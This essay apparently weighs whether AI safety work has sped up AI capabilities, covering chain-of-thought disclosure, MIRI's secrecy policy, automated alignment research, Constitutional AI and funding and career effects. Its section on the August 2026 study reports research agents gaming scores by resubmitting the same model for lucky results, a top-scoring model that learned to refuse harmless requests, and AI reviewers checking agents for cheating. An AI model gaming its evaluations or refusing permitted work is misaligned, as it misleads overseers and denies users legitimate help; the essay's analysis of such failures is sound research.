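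The idea of chain-of-thought prompting was public within weeks of people getting access to GPT-3. It took another 18 months to become famous, so wider publicity could have saved at most 18 months, and probably much less, because few models were large enough to benefit for most of that period and the GSM8K math benchmark did not exist until near the end of it. Reynolds and McDonell had the time and money to compare prompts on only one task, translation from French, whereas Google could test the method on many tasks with a model three times the size of GPT-3.

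Publicizing the method earlier might not have brought later advances forward by the same amount either. OpenAI released its first model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning more than two and a half years after the Google paper. For at least part of that time, something other than ignorance of the method was holding developers back.

These discoveries were not fully independent. Reynolds and McDonell say that they built on the users' experiments. The scratchpad paper and the chain-of-thought paper both came largely from Google and share an author, Maarten Bosma. Counting each appearance of the idea as a separate discovery therefore exaggerates how quickly someone else would have found it if one discoverer had kept it private. But Google would probably have found the idea without the AI Dungeon players. In 2017 researchers had already trained a model to explain its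 solutions to math problems in words, and the solutions in GSM8K came with written steps.

Keeping a method like this private can also harm safety. *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a page in Andy Matuschak's notes, calls the episode an interesting case study in AI risk, because people learned a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper that a model already in public use was much more capable than they had thought. Anyone who tests a model for dangerous abilities needs to know the prompts that bring those abilities out. If the few people who know them keep quiet, the tests will make the model look safer than it is.

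### MIRI's policy of not disclosing research

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares then led, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. 307th, who quotes the announcement in *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, says that MIRI was worried about advancing capabilities when there might be little time left. MIRI's researchers also held back in private conversations with other alignment researchers.

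A former MIRI researcher later concluded that the institute had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). According to the researcher, MIRI believed that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. It also believed that if they discussed their work with other alignment researchers, this way of thinking would spread through the field and eventually reach OpenAI, where it would speed up capabilities. The researcher thinks MIRI didn't have enough evidence for this and should have shared more.

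This criticism looks right, at least about conversations. A way of thinking is much harder to copy than a prompting trick, and each step from a conversation at MIRI to a better model at OpenAI was speculative. OpenAI's progress in the following years came mostly from larger models and human feedback, neither of which obviously needed anything from MIRI. But outsiders can't judge the whole policy because they don't know what MIRI withheld. A commenter on 307th's essay makes this point and adds that the secret work may not have been alignment research.

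Ngo cites the policy, along with Janus's silence, as an example of people with few resources giving up money, prestige or power for the sake of safety. His essay also suggests a less selfless reason. As he understands it, MIRI at one time used its doubts about aligning ordinary AI systems to justify trying to build AGI itself. An organisation with that ambition might want to keep its best ideas private even if it wasn't worried about anyone else's capabilities.

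The same commenter on 307th's essay makes a good argument for keeping some ideas quiet. If an idea is important and true, other people will necessarily find it on the way to AGI, so a researcher who has it early can think about it privately until someone else publishes it, then discuss it freely. The commenter often does this, deciding case by case, but finds the decisions stressful and expects never to know whether they were right.

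307th objects that anyone who works out how to align a general intelligence will have to know a lot about building one. Promising alignment ideas will therefore tend to have implications for capabilities, and researchers who avoid or hide all such ideas will have little left to work on. Waiting for someone else to publish an idea does little harm if the idea will only help safety late in AI development, but much more if safety researchers need years to develop it and could have started early.

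### Credit for steps not taken

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, describes a more recent case in a comment on *What just happened?*. At the group's first retreat, in early 2023, participants discussed how language models were limited by having no space to think in, as people have with paper or a whiteboard. They also discussed why the models would be weak agents and possible remedies, including harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities. The group wrote nothing about them and went on to study agents made up of other agents.

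Kulveit complains that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping people and getting funding until 2026.

The group's silence probably gained very little time. Papers on scratchpads had been public for more than a year, and AutoGPT, a simple harness for GPT-4, came out that spring. The group may still have made a real sacrifice, because researchers who hold back an idea lose the attention they would have received for it, whether or not someone else publishes it a month later.

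Ngo replied that communities that give people credit for steps they didn't take, or for jobs they turned down, will be far better at achieving their goals in the long run, even if they stay small. Another participant said that someone who expects AI to kill everyone should much prefer trouble with funding to a well-paid job that hastens it. Kulveit doubted that most people could keep this up. In his experience, people's beliefs shift until the rewarding choice looks harmless or even helpful, and they rarely decide to do harm for money. He would therefore rather change the incentives than rely on self-sacrifice.

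But a community that wants to reward restraint needs some way to recognise it. As one commenter remarked, anyone can claim not to have done something. Another pointed out that people who refuse to work at an AI company usually look the same as people who couldn't have got a job there. Marks accepts that impact is easier to see when people act than when they hold back, which biases later assessments in favour of acting.

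Researchers also keep work private for reasons other than safety, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference. Marks says that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work is dull or would reveal details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some of it would also make models more commercially valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the race or don't want to help competitors.

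One commenter suggested that researchers post a hash of each idea they withhold. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but the author can reveal the text later and prove that it existed when the hash was posted. Someone who had considered doing this replied that showing you had a good version of an idea takes a lot of writing, and perhaps experiments, which isn't worth it for an idea you don't plan to pursue. A person could also post hundreds of hashes and reveal only the ideas that worked. Another reply was that having an idea is a small part of the difficulty of advancing capabilities, in which case even a proven early insight might not have led to anything.

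Another proposal was to assign blame for harmful acts instead of rewarding restraint, much as a government might tax pollution. This would be easier to apply because acts leave a record, though someone would still have to estimate how much harm each one did.

Most of the evidence for restraint comes from accounts people gave years later. Kulveit and the EleutherAI commenter described their decisions in 2026, when everyone knew that scratchpads, harnesses and step-by-step reasoning had worked. People have much less reason to mention ideas they held back that would have failed. The posts and papers of 2020 and 2021 show that someone could have known about chain-of-thought prompting early, but they don't show who stayed quiet about it or why. Even the evidence that Anthropic chose to hold back a chatbot before ChatGPT is largely Amodei's word, and a commenter who brought it up wanted confirmation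 from someone with less at stake.

MIRI's policy is the exception, because the institute announced it in advance. But the announcement shows only that MIRI meant to withhold research, not that any of the research would have sped up AI. Other important ideas may remain unknown, because someone careful enough to hide an idea may never mention having had it.

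## Automated alignment research

Chain-of-thought prompting was a single idea, and anyone who found it early could choose not to spread it. Automated alignment research has a more general aim, which is to build AI agents that come up with ideas and test them. An agent that can do this for safety can probably do it for capabilities too, so the possible externality is a general ability to do research.

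Anthropic published several projects of this kind in 2026. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains language models, with little human help, to correct safety failures. In April, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) described agents that worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. People will face the same problem if AI becomes more capable than they are. Anthropic reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

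### How the August 2026 study worked

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten common alignment failures, one at a time (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each failure, they chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

Four agents began by surveying the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code and rejected it if the training data came from the benchmarks or from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a forum, where the other agents could copy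 or extend the method.

The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. On each benchmark this is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

so a method that raises a model from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33 per cent.

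| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States what it "knows" to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
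| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it should express doubt | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly worked when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and another grades the result.

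The later benchmark gains may be worth less than they look. On the Petri test for deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a model trained with a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and one trained with the winning method scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only two failures and leave open whether the improvement had levelled off.

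### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

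The study does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see how their ideas performed and revise them over roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure, and the people could not. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning attempt is. Researchers at the leading companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

Anthropic's summary gives a starker contrast, with the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 per cent. This seems to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. The best human idea for deception closed at least half the gap and used the same main mechanism as the agents' best method, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

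In a further test, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 did not, and the two groups reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them. But people still supplied most of the ideas through published research. Every run began with a survey of human research, and the agents stayed close to it. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods followed an approach that Google researchers had published in 2023.

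### Effects on general capabilities

The study measured general capabilities mainly to catch losses. Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method if its 95 per cent confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the original model's.

MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and GSM8K scores for seven. IFEval scores fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. With only 200 prompts, the check would have missed most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but does not show that capabilities are unchanged. The abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", but the results better fit the wording in Chen and colleagues' blog post,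 "largely preserving".

By Hendrycks's test, these methods improved safety with no capabilities externality, and may even have made the models slightly less capable. But that test applies to the models being trained, and the worry here is about the agents doing the training. The study did not measure how good those agents would be at capabilities research, or how much its methods could speed up such research.

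### Training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

The last experiment used a slightly weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of its alignment training. This time Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent training methods, and it had to address all ten failures together.

It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap as measured by Petri. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent.

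Chen and colleagues compare the 2,400 examples with roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, an open model, and more than 1.4 million for Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. The real reduction in data is probably much smaller, because the checkpoint had already learned from some alignment data and the other two datasets were meant to make a model helpful in general, not only to fix ten failures. The final score also came from the same kind of audit that the agent had been optimising for. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not apply to alignment overall. They did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they report no capability scores for this experiment.

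### What would carry over to capabilities research

The agents' research skill would carry over most easily. They read papers, designed datasets, wrote training code and learned from failed experiments, which is all ordinary machine-learning work. A developer could replace their deception benchmark with a mathematics one. The agents also cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour.

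But Opus 4.8 already had this skill, and the study did not improve it. The externality would be larger if a company trained its next model on tasks like these. They are convenient for reinforcement learning because each attempt ends with a numerical score, and the resulting model would probably be better at research in general.

Much of the tooling is equally general, and Chen and colleagues have published the code. A forum and a literature survey would help agents working on any measurable goal. When they removed the shared forum in a sycophancy experiment, the best score fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though they ran each version only once. But other people were already building similar systems. The study cites PostTrainBench, a separate benchmark that tests whether agents can automate the later stages of training language models. Publishing the code therefore probably saved competitors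 only a little engineering time.

It is less clear whether the small dataset would help. Jan Leike, an RLHF researcher now at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions are very effective at making models behave better. A few thousand examples can discourage a model from lying when it already has the correct information, but they may do little for a model that can't solve a problem. The saving still has commercial value because a company that spends less on alignment training can release its models sooner.

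### The argument over automating alignment research

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that making models better at alignment research is extremely similar to making them better at capabilities research. He says people justify automating alignment research by imagining situations in which the two skills differ. He expects this work to speed up recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, by much more than its supporters think. He can easily picture researchers inventing reasoning models along the way if they had tried to automate alignment research a few years earlier, especially if they had wanted AI to reason better about concepts.

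This example is a thought experiment, but the mechanism is plausible. Alignment theory requires long chains of reasoning, and a method that improved such reasoning would also have helped with mathematics and programming.

Leike argues for automating alignment research because aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is difficult. He thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than solve the problem themselves. Human experts could still read and understand its work, and if people could eventually have solved the problem, the model could too.

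Leike considers this goal close. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code and does most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll around the release of Opus 4.5, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success. He hopes to make progress on them by having models try many things, filter the results and replicate the most interesting ones.

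The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar case in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, but pays more attention to the overlap with capabilities research. He argues mainly that if AI systems take over capabilities research while safety depends on slow and scarce human researchers, the humans will probably run out of time. He accepts that the two kinds of research are closely tied, and that methods for judging AI work are central to both. He writes that this overlap might make safety researchers worry about externalities, but should also comfort them, because companies will have strong financial reasons to solve the shared problems.

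As with early scaling, though, safety gains little from early work on problems that companies would solve anyway. Carlsmith answers that companies may solve them too late, after capabilities have begun to accelerate.

The disagreement depends heavily on what would happen otherwise. Suppose dangerous AI is 10 years away at today's pace, and alignment researchers finish 10 useful projects a year.

| What AI agents do | Years until dangerous AI | Alignment projects finished |
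|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 |
| Make capabilities research 5 times faster | 2 | 20 |
| Make capabilities research 5 times faster and alignment research 3 times faster | 2 | 60 |
| Make capabilities research 6 times faster and alignment research 3 times faster | 1.7 | 50 |

In the last row, work on alignment agents has the side effect of speeding up capabilities research further. This is still much better than the second row, where companies automate only capabilities research, but much worse than the first row, where nobody automates anything. Carlsmith assumes that the second row is the realistic alternative, and he is probably right, since companies would want agents that can write code and run experiments even if nobody cared about alignment.

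The table also assumes that an agent's alignment project is worth as much as a person's. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this for empirical work, which experiments can test, and much less so for conceptual work, where people rely mostly on thinking and arguing. He hopes to automate empirical work first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure, so their results support only the first step. They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

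A commenter on Leike's post argues that human scientists correct one another partly because they make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle mistake, and the copies that check the work may miss it too. The commenter adds that small judgements, such as which results look worth reporting, occur throughout a research project, so people can't check them separately.

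The August study offers a little evidence on checking agents' work. Claude models reviewed 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 became a reported method. But the reviewers came from the same model family as the agents, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

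### AI-written feedback

Both Leike's fuzzy tasks and Carlsmith's conceptual research need someone to judge work that no program can check. In RLHF, people do the judging. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave part of this job to a model.

Bai and colleagues wrote a short list of principles, their "constitution". They had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its own answers by these principles and rewrite them, and then trained it to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, the model produced pairs of answers, and an AI chose the better one in each pair according to a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons of harmlessness in training the reward model, though people still compared answers for helpfulness. Their stated purpose was alignment, and they wanted AI to help supervise other AI systems as those systems became more capable.

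Human feedback is expensive, which gave other developers a more ordinary reason to use AI feedback. In 2023 Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google trained some models to summarise text using AI feedback and others using human feedback. People preferred the summaries to those of a model trained without either 71 per cent of the time with AI feedback and 73 per cent with human feedback. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported using the Constitutional AI approach for its V3 model, with V3's own votes as feedback on tasks that lack checkable answers. The company said the method significantly improved results in subjective evaluations. This is unusually direct evidence that a capabilities developer used a technique from an alignment project.

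By 2025 several groups were using rubrics, or written marking schemes, as rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, gave each question its own list of criteria. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and one version of the reward is

r = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a medical question gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7. The Chinese company Moonshot AI also had its Kimi K2 model judge its own answers against rubrics. Both projects aimed to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, which is capabilities research.

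Alignment projects use the same tools. In the Opus 4.8 experiment of 2026, an AI judge graded each conversation against written rubrics, and Sonnet 5 used the grades to choose between sets of training data. For jailbreaks, a clear refusal scored 1 and concrete help with the harmful request scored 8 to 10.

An alignment project introduced the best-known form of AI feedback, and commercial developers did much of the work of extending it to other tasks. Those developers would probably have arrived at something similar without Anthropic. In 2021, Microsoft researchers had proposed using GPT-3 to label data more cheaply, and within a week of the Constitutional AI paper, an academic team released *Self-Instruct*, a method for training a model on instructions and answers it had written itself. Once models could judge text fairly well, using them instead of paid annotators was an obvious way to save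 money.

Ngo sees Constitutional AI as the start of a bad habit. He says Anthropic went on to have models write evaluations and help look for one another's flaws. He suspects the company now relies on AI so much that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

Chen and colleagues' work on larger models shows how AI grading can mislead. Their agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the combined measure, more than twice the 21.6 of the version the researchers accepted, but it had become measurably more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers rejected it only because they had expected agents to find this shortcut and had added a separate check for it.

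## Which contributions the worry is about

The seven cases differ in who did the work, what they said it was for, how much it changed and how soon someone else would have done it.

| Case | Safety-motivated people? | Stated alignment purpose? | Effect on capabilities | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU and MMLU | Yes | No | GELU very small; MMLU gave developers a target | GELU within eight months; MMLU probably slower |
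| Founding of DeepMind and OpenAI | Several of the founders | No, though OpenAI promised safety | Very large | Disputed |
| Scaling up language models | Many of the leaders | Mostly not | Very large | Scaling law within months; a model like GPT-3 perhaps a year or two later |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Small on tests, large commercially | Probably within a few years |
| Induction heads and H3 | Yes for the discovery | Yes for the discovery, no for H3 | Small | Probably within months |
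| Chain-of-thought prompting | Those who kept quiet about it | No | Large | Already public |
| Automated alignment research | Presumably | Yes | Nobody has measured it | Companies would build research agents anyway |

If we assign credit by person, the safety community had a part in six of the seven cases. The exception is chain-of-thought prompting, where the safety-motivated people tried not to spread the idea. If we assign credit by project, alignment research gets credit for three: RLHF, the discovery of induction heads, and automated alignment research. If we assign credit by effect, and subtract what others would soon have done anyway, the companies and the scaling of language models probably deserve the most, and neither was an alignment project. RLHF is the only alignment project in the table that may already have had a large effect, depending on how much of ChatGPT's success is attributed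 to it.

We can't use these counts to estimate how often safety work speeds up AI, because people tend to cite the cases where it did. A list of famous cases leaves out projects like Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 method for detecting a classifier's mistakes, which did nothing to speed up AI.

### Four claims that share a name

Someone who says that safety research speeds up AI may mean any of four things, and each would call for a different remedy.

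| Claim | Main evidence | Remedy if true |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing alignment results gives developers ideas | RLHF, induction heads, Constitutional AI | Publish less |
| Money labelled "safety" pays for capabilities | Grants to AI companies | Fund different work |
| Careers begun for safety end in capabilities work | The scaling of language models | Give different career advice |
| Concern about safety leads people to found or strengthen AI companies | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Don't found or join them |

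People often answer a question about one of these claims with evidence for another. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who was sure that alignment research had advanced capabilities asked for tangible examples. One person cited OpenAI, saying its purpose had slipped from alignment to capabilities. This may be a fair complaint about OpenAI, but it doesn't show that a developer learned anything from an alignment paper.

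GELU isn't evidence that published alignment results give developers ideas, because the GELU paper was not an alignment result. Even if researchers had kept all alignment results private since 2015, Hendrycks and Gimpel could still have published GELU, and Google could still have used it in BERT.

Two other cases are better evidence that ideas have passed from alignment projects to people building more capable models. The H3 paper took one of its two main tests from Anthropic's work on induction heads, and DeepSeek used Anthropic's Constitutional AI approach to train V3. But other researchers were already close to something similar, so publishing these ideas probably saved the developers months at most, though RLHF may have saved developers more time.

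**Money.** The seven cases contain little evidence about money given for safety. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk bought shares in DeepMind, but nobody described those investments as safety grants. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, $30 million over three years, is a clearer example. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over how OpenAI handled safety, and it got a board seat, but OpenAI could spend the money on its general work.

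Christiano has defended funding of this kind. According to Open Philanthropy's published notes of a conversation with him, he thought a funder concerned about safety would probably reduce the risks by entering the field, even if it paid for work that might speed up advanced AI, because its involvement might make the field more safety-oriented. He was highly uncertain whether faster progress is bad overall. It might leave society less prepared, but advanced AI could also help with other threats to humanity.

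The grant can explain only a small part of OpenAI's growth, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Investors concerned about safety have put much more into Anthropic. Tallinn, who led its first funding round, often hears that someone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it. He thinks critics wrongly imply that AI would have developed much more slowly without his money. But he accepts that the criticism is fair when one judges an investor's policy by what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way adopted it.

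Money can also help capabilities indirectly. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2025, three people from Epoch founded a start-up to supply training data that would help AI replace human workers. The grants had paid for research on trends, so this is better evidence that people's career moves can help capabilities than that grants can.

**Careers.** Amodei and Irving went from safety work to scaling up language models, and Schulman drew several people who cared about alignment into WebGPT. Anyone who excludes this work as not really alignment research will find that alignment research did little harm, but will miss what some people who had set out to make AI safe went on to do. Hendrycks went the other way, from GELU to safety.

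*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025) accuses a whole group of researchers of choosing, from the start, courses of action that significantly sped up AI development or locked it in. It also criticises 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, for still recommending that talented engineers join Anthropic.

Figures on less famous careers are more reassuring. MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research, found that 49 per cent of its former participants had jobs or internships in alignment or AI control, 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 per cent were working on capabilities. Someone from MATS later put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs among its alumni at 8 to 1, which is still a large majority but a much smaller one than in the earlier figures. Either more alumni move to capabilities as time passes,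 or the later count used different categories.

Supporters of such programmes argue that safety gains even if many participants go into capabilities research, because the safety field is so small. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. This is progress if the balance between the two fields matters, but less clearly so if the total amount of time does. A head count also gives every career the same weight, though one participant who leads the next GPT-3 may matter more than 99 who do useful safety research.

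A list restricted to alignment research leaves out all three companies, because none of them is a piece of research. In one LessWrong discussion, a participant argued that if helping to create AI companies counts as capabilities work, the safety community did a very significant fraction of the past decade's capabilities work. In another, a participant argued that if the companies count as a result of recruiting people to work on AI risk, that recruitment has probably done far more harm than good.

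Habryka thought this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including a public record of having worried about AI for a long time and for altruistic reasons. He expects some recruitment to be very good for the world and some to be very bad. Roughly, he distrusts programmes that send people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI, and trusts those that place people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on.

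People motivated by safety may have less effect on the pace of AI progress in future. One participant argued that they had so much influence on the companies because most machine-learning researchers did not yet take AGI seriously. Now that many do, persuading one more person to work on safety should speed up AI much less. An opponent replied that most of these researchers discuss AGI only because it has become socially acceptable, and that people who think for themselves about advanced AI still work out the plan that others follow. The opponent cited Anthropic, which took recursive self-improvement more seriously than its rivals and caught up with them from far behind.

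### Critch's argument about usable products

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has followed debates about existential risk for about 15 years, argued in 2024 that alignment advances almost always bring advanced AI closer. He reasoned that companies almost immediately use any improvement in making AI do what people want, which makes their products more useful to customers and their internal tools more useful to their own developers.

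This can happen even if no technical insight leaks. Suppose a company finds a way to stop its coding assistant from deleting files that users want to keep, and publishes nothing about it. More programmers trust the assistant enough to pay for it, and the company spends the extra revenue on training a larger model. Its own engineers also work faster. Rivals see the sales and invest more, even though they learn nothing about the method.

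Critch gives several examples of alignment advances that people could use to build unsafe AI. An obedient system can help them write code, a use he notes was once considered science fiction and is now standard practice. A truthful system can answer their questions. Tools for seeing inside models help developers work faster by showing them what they are building.

*When is AI safety research harmful* makes a related point about deployment. A company may hold back a powerful system because the people in charge don't want to die, or because catastrophic failures would make it unprofitable, just as nobody could make money from a house-cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies. Safety research can remove the commercial reason by fixing the failures that customers would notice. If rarer and worse failures remain, only the company's own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong, can stop it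 from deploying the system.

RLHF fits Critch's argument better than it fits the argument about ideas. OpenAI developed the method and sold the product, so it could have launched ChatGPT even if it had never published the InstructGPT paper. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam results, but it made OpenAI's models much easier to use. H3 fits the argument about ideas better, because it depended on a published finding and made no product safer. Rules about which papers to publish could have delayed H3 but would have had little effect on ChatGPT.

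A usable model does not create a boom by itself, though. In *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* (2023), Altman says the model for ChatGPT had been available to outside developers for about ten months before OpenAI built ChatGPT. He had expected someone else to build a chat product with it, and felt that "the pieces were there for a while". A commenter on the transcript points out that OpenAI had long prohibited most of the interesting uses of chatbots, which makes it less surprising that nobody built one. Either way, both OpenAI's product decisions and its alignment research affected the timing.

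Hendrycks accepts that safety is commercially valuable and that improving it could therefore hasten the danger, but he considers this effect very small compared with the effect of working directly on capabilities. He also points out that the same argument would count against any discussion of extinction risk, since it draws attention to AI and might attract investment, yet he doesn't think people should keep quiet about the risk. This example is less far-fetched than Hendrycks probably intended, because worry about AI helped lead to the founding of both DeepMind and OpenAI.

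Critch does not conclude that people should stop doing alignment research. He thinks faster progress can sometimes make humanity safer, for instance by reducing an overhang, and he was happy with how quickly OpenAI released GPT-4 because it helped the public come to grips with AI. He mainly advises researchers to work out who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. He has no simple rule for this, and says that whether any area of technical research is safe depends on who uses it.

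### Christiano's estimate of less than 1 per cent

In January 2023, Hendrycks commented on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and had brought many billions of dollars into AGI projects. Christiano replied with a general estimate. If 10 per cent of researchers worked on safety and none of them worried at all about advancing capabilities as a side effect, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent. He estimated that even 10 per cent more people working on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because the field is already crowded and progress also depends on computing power. He expected safety researchers to add less because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

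Christiano gave no formula, but a simple one fits his numbers. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. If 10 per cent more researchers add 3 per cent, then 1.1^λ = 1.03, and λ is about 0.31. Let *q* be the amount that a safety researcher adds to capabilities by accident, as a share of what a capabilities researcher adds on purpose. With ten safety researchers for every hundred capabilities researchers, the speed-up is

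(1 + 0.1q)^λ − 1

This comes to 1 per cent when *q* is one-third. Christiano's estimate therefore implies that a safety researcher's side effects are worth less than a third of a capabilities researcher's work. The table shows how much sooner, under different assumptions, the field would finish work that would otherwise take ten years.

| Assumption | q | λ | Speed-up | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
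| Upper end of Christiano's estimate | 1/3 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 5 weeks |
| Safety work rarely helps capabilities | 1/10 | 0.31 | 0.3% | 11 days |
| Safety researchers help as much as capabilities researchers | 1 | 0.31 | 3.0% | 3½ months |
| Safety researchers help three times as much | 3 | 0.31 | 8.5% | 9 months |
| No crowding, and computing power is no limit | 1/3 | 1 | 3.3% | 4 months |

Even if each safety researcher incidentally advanced capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities researcher does, safety research would save developers only a few months in a decade. To save them most of a year, each safety researcher would have to advance capabilities several times as much as a full-time capabilities researcher.

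One person who replied to Christiano held a similar view. This person thought some of the most valuable ideas come from people concerned about safety, who are unusually able to picture AGI and look for designs more interesting than "stack more layers". The person cited Christiano's own early work on human feedback and the H3 paper as examples.

Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many such ideas, but thought the ideas were mostly irrelevant to progress. He said the whole field persistently overrates clever ideas and underrates spending money on larger models. He thought that if safety people had sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially through GPT-3. In his view, people who cared about safety had deliberately done something there that they expected to be a big advance in capabilities, and such decisions were a much more plausible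 source of acceleration than side effects of safety research.

The estimate therefore applies to accidental side effects of safety research, and leaves out most of what safety-motivated people did at OpenAI and DeepMind. Someone could accept it and still think the safety community has sped up AI by years.

**One rare large success.** The estimate is an average, and as with interpretability papers, it can be small even if there is a slight chance of disaster. Suppose safety researchers complete 100 projects in a decade, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing advanced AI forward by a year. On average, the projects together bring it forward by a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, which matches the top row of the table. But there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them has any effect, and a 10 per cent chance that they bring it forward by a year or more.

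RLHF may have been the rare success. Suppose ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by a year and RLHF was responsible for a quarter of that. RLHF alone would then have brought it forward by three months, more than twice as much as Christiano's estimate allows for all safety research in ten years. If ChatGPT brought AI forward by only one to four weeks, as Christiano believed in early 2023, RLHF's share would be well within his estimate. He called his figures a rough a priori argument and said people should look at the facts of each case. For RLHF, that means first estimating how far ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward.

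*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) objects to this kind of estimate because early gains compound. One of its defenders gives the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment. If that money grows by 20 per cent a year, it exceeds $12 billion after ten years, so a small push now could bring about a catastrophe much earlier.

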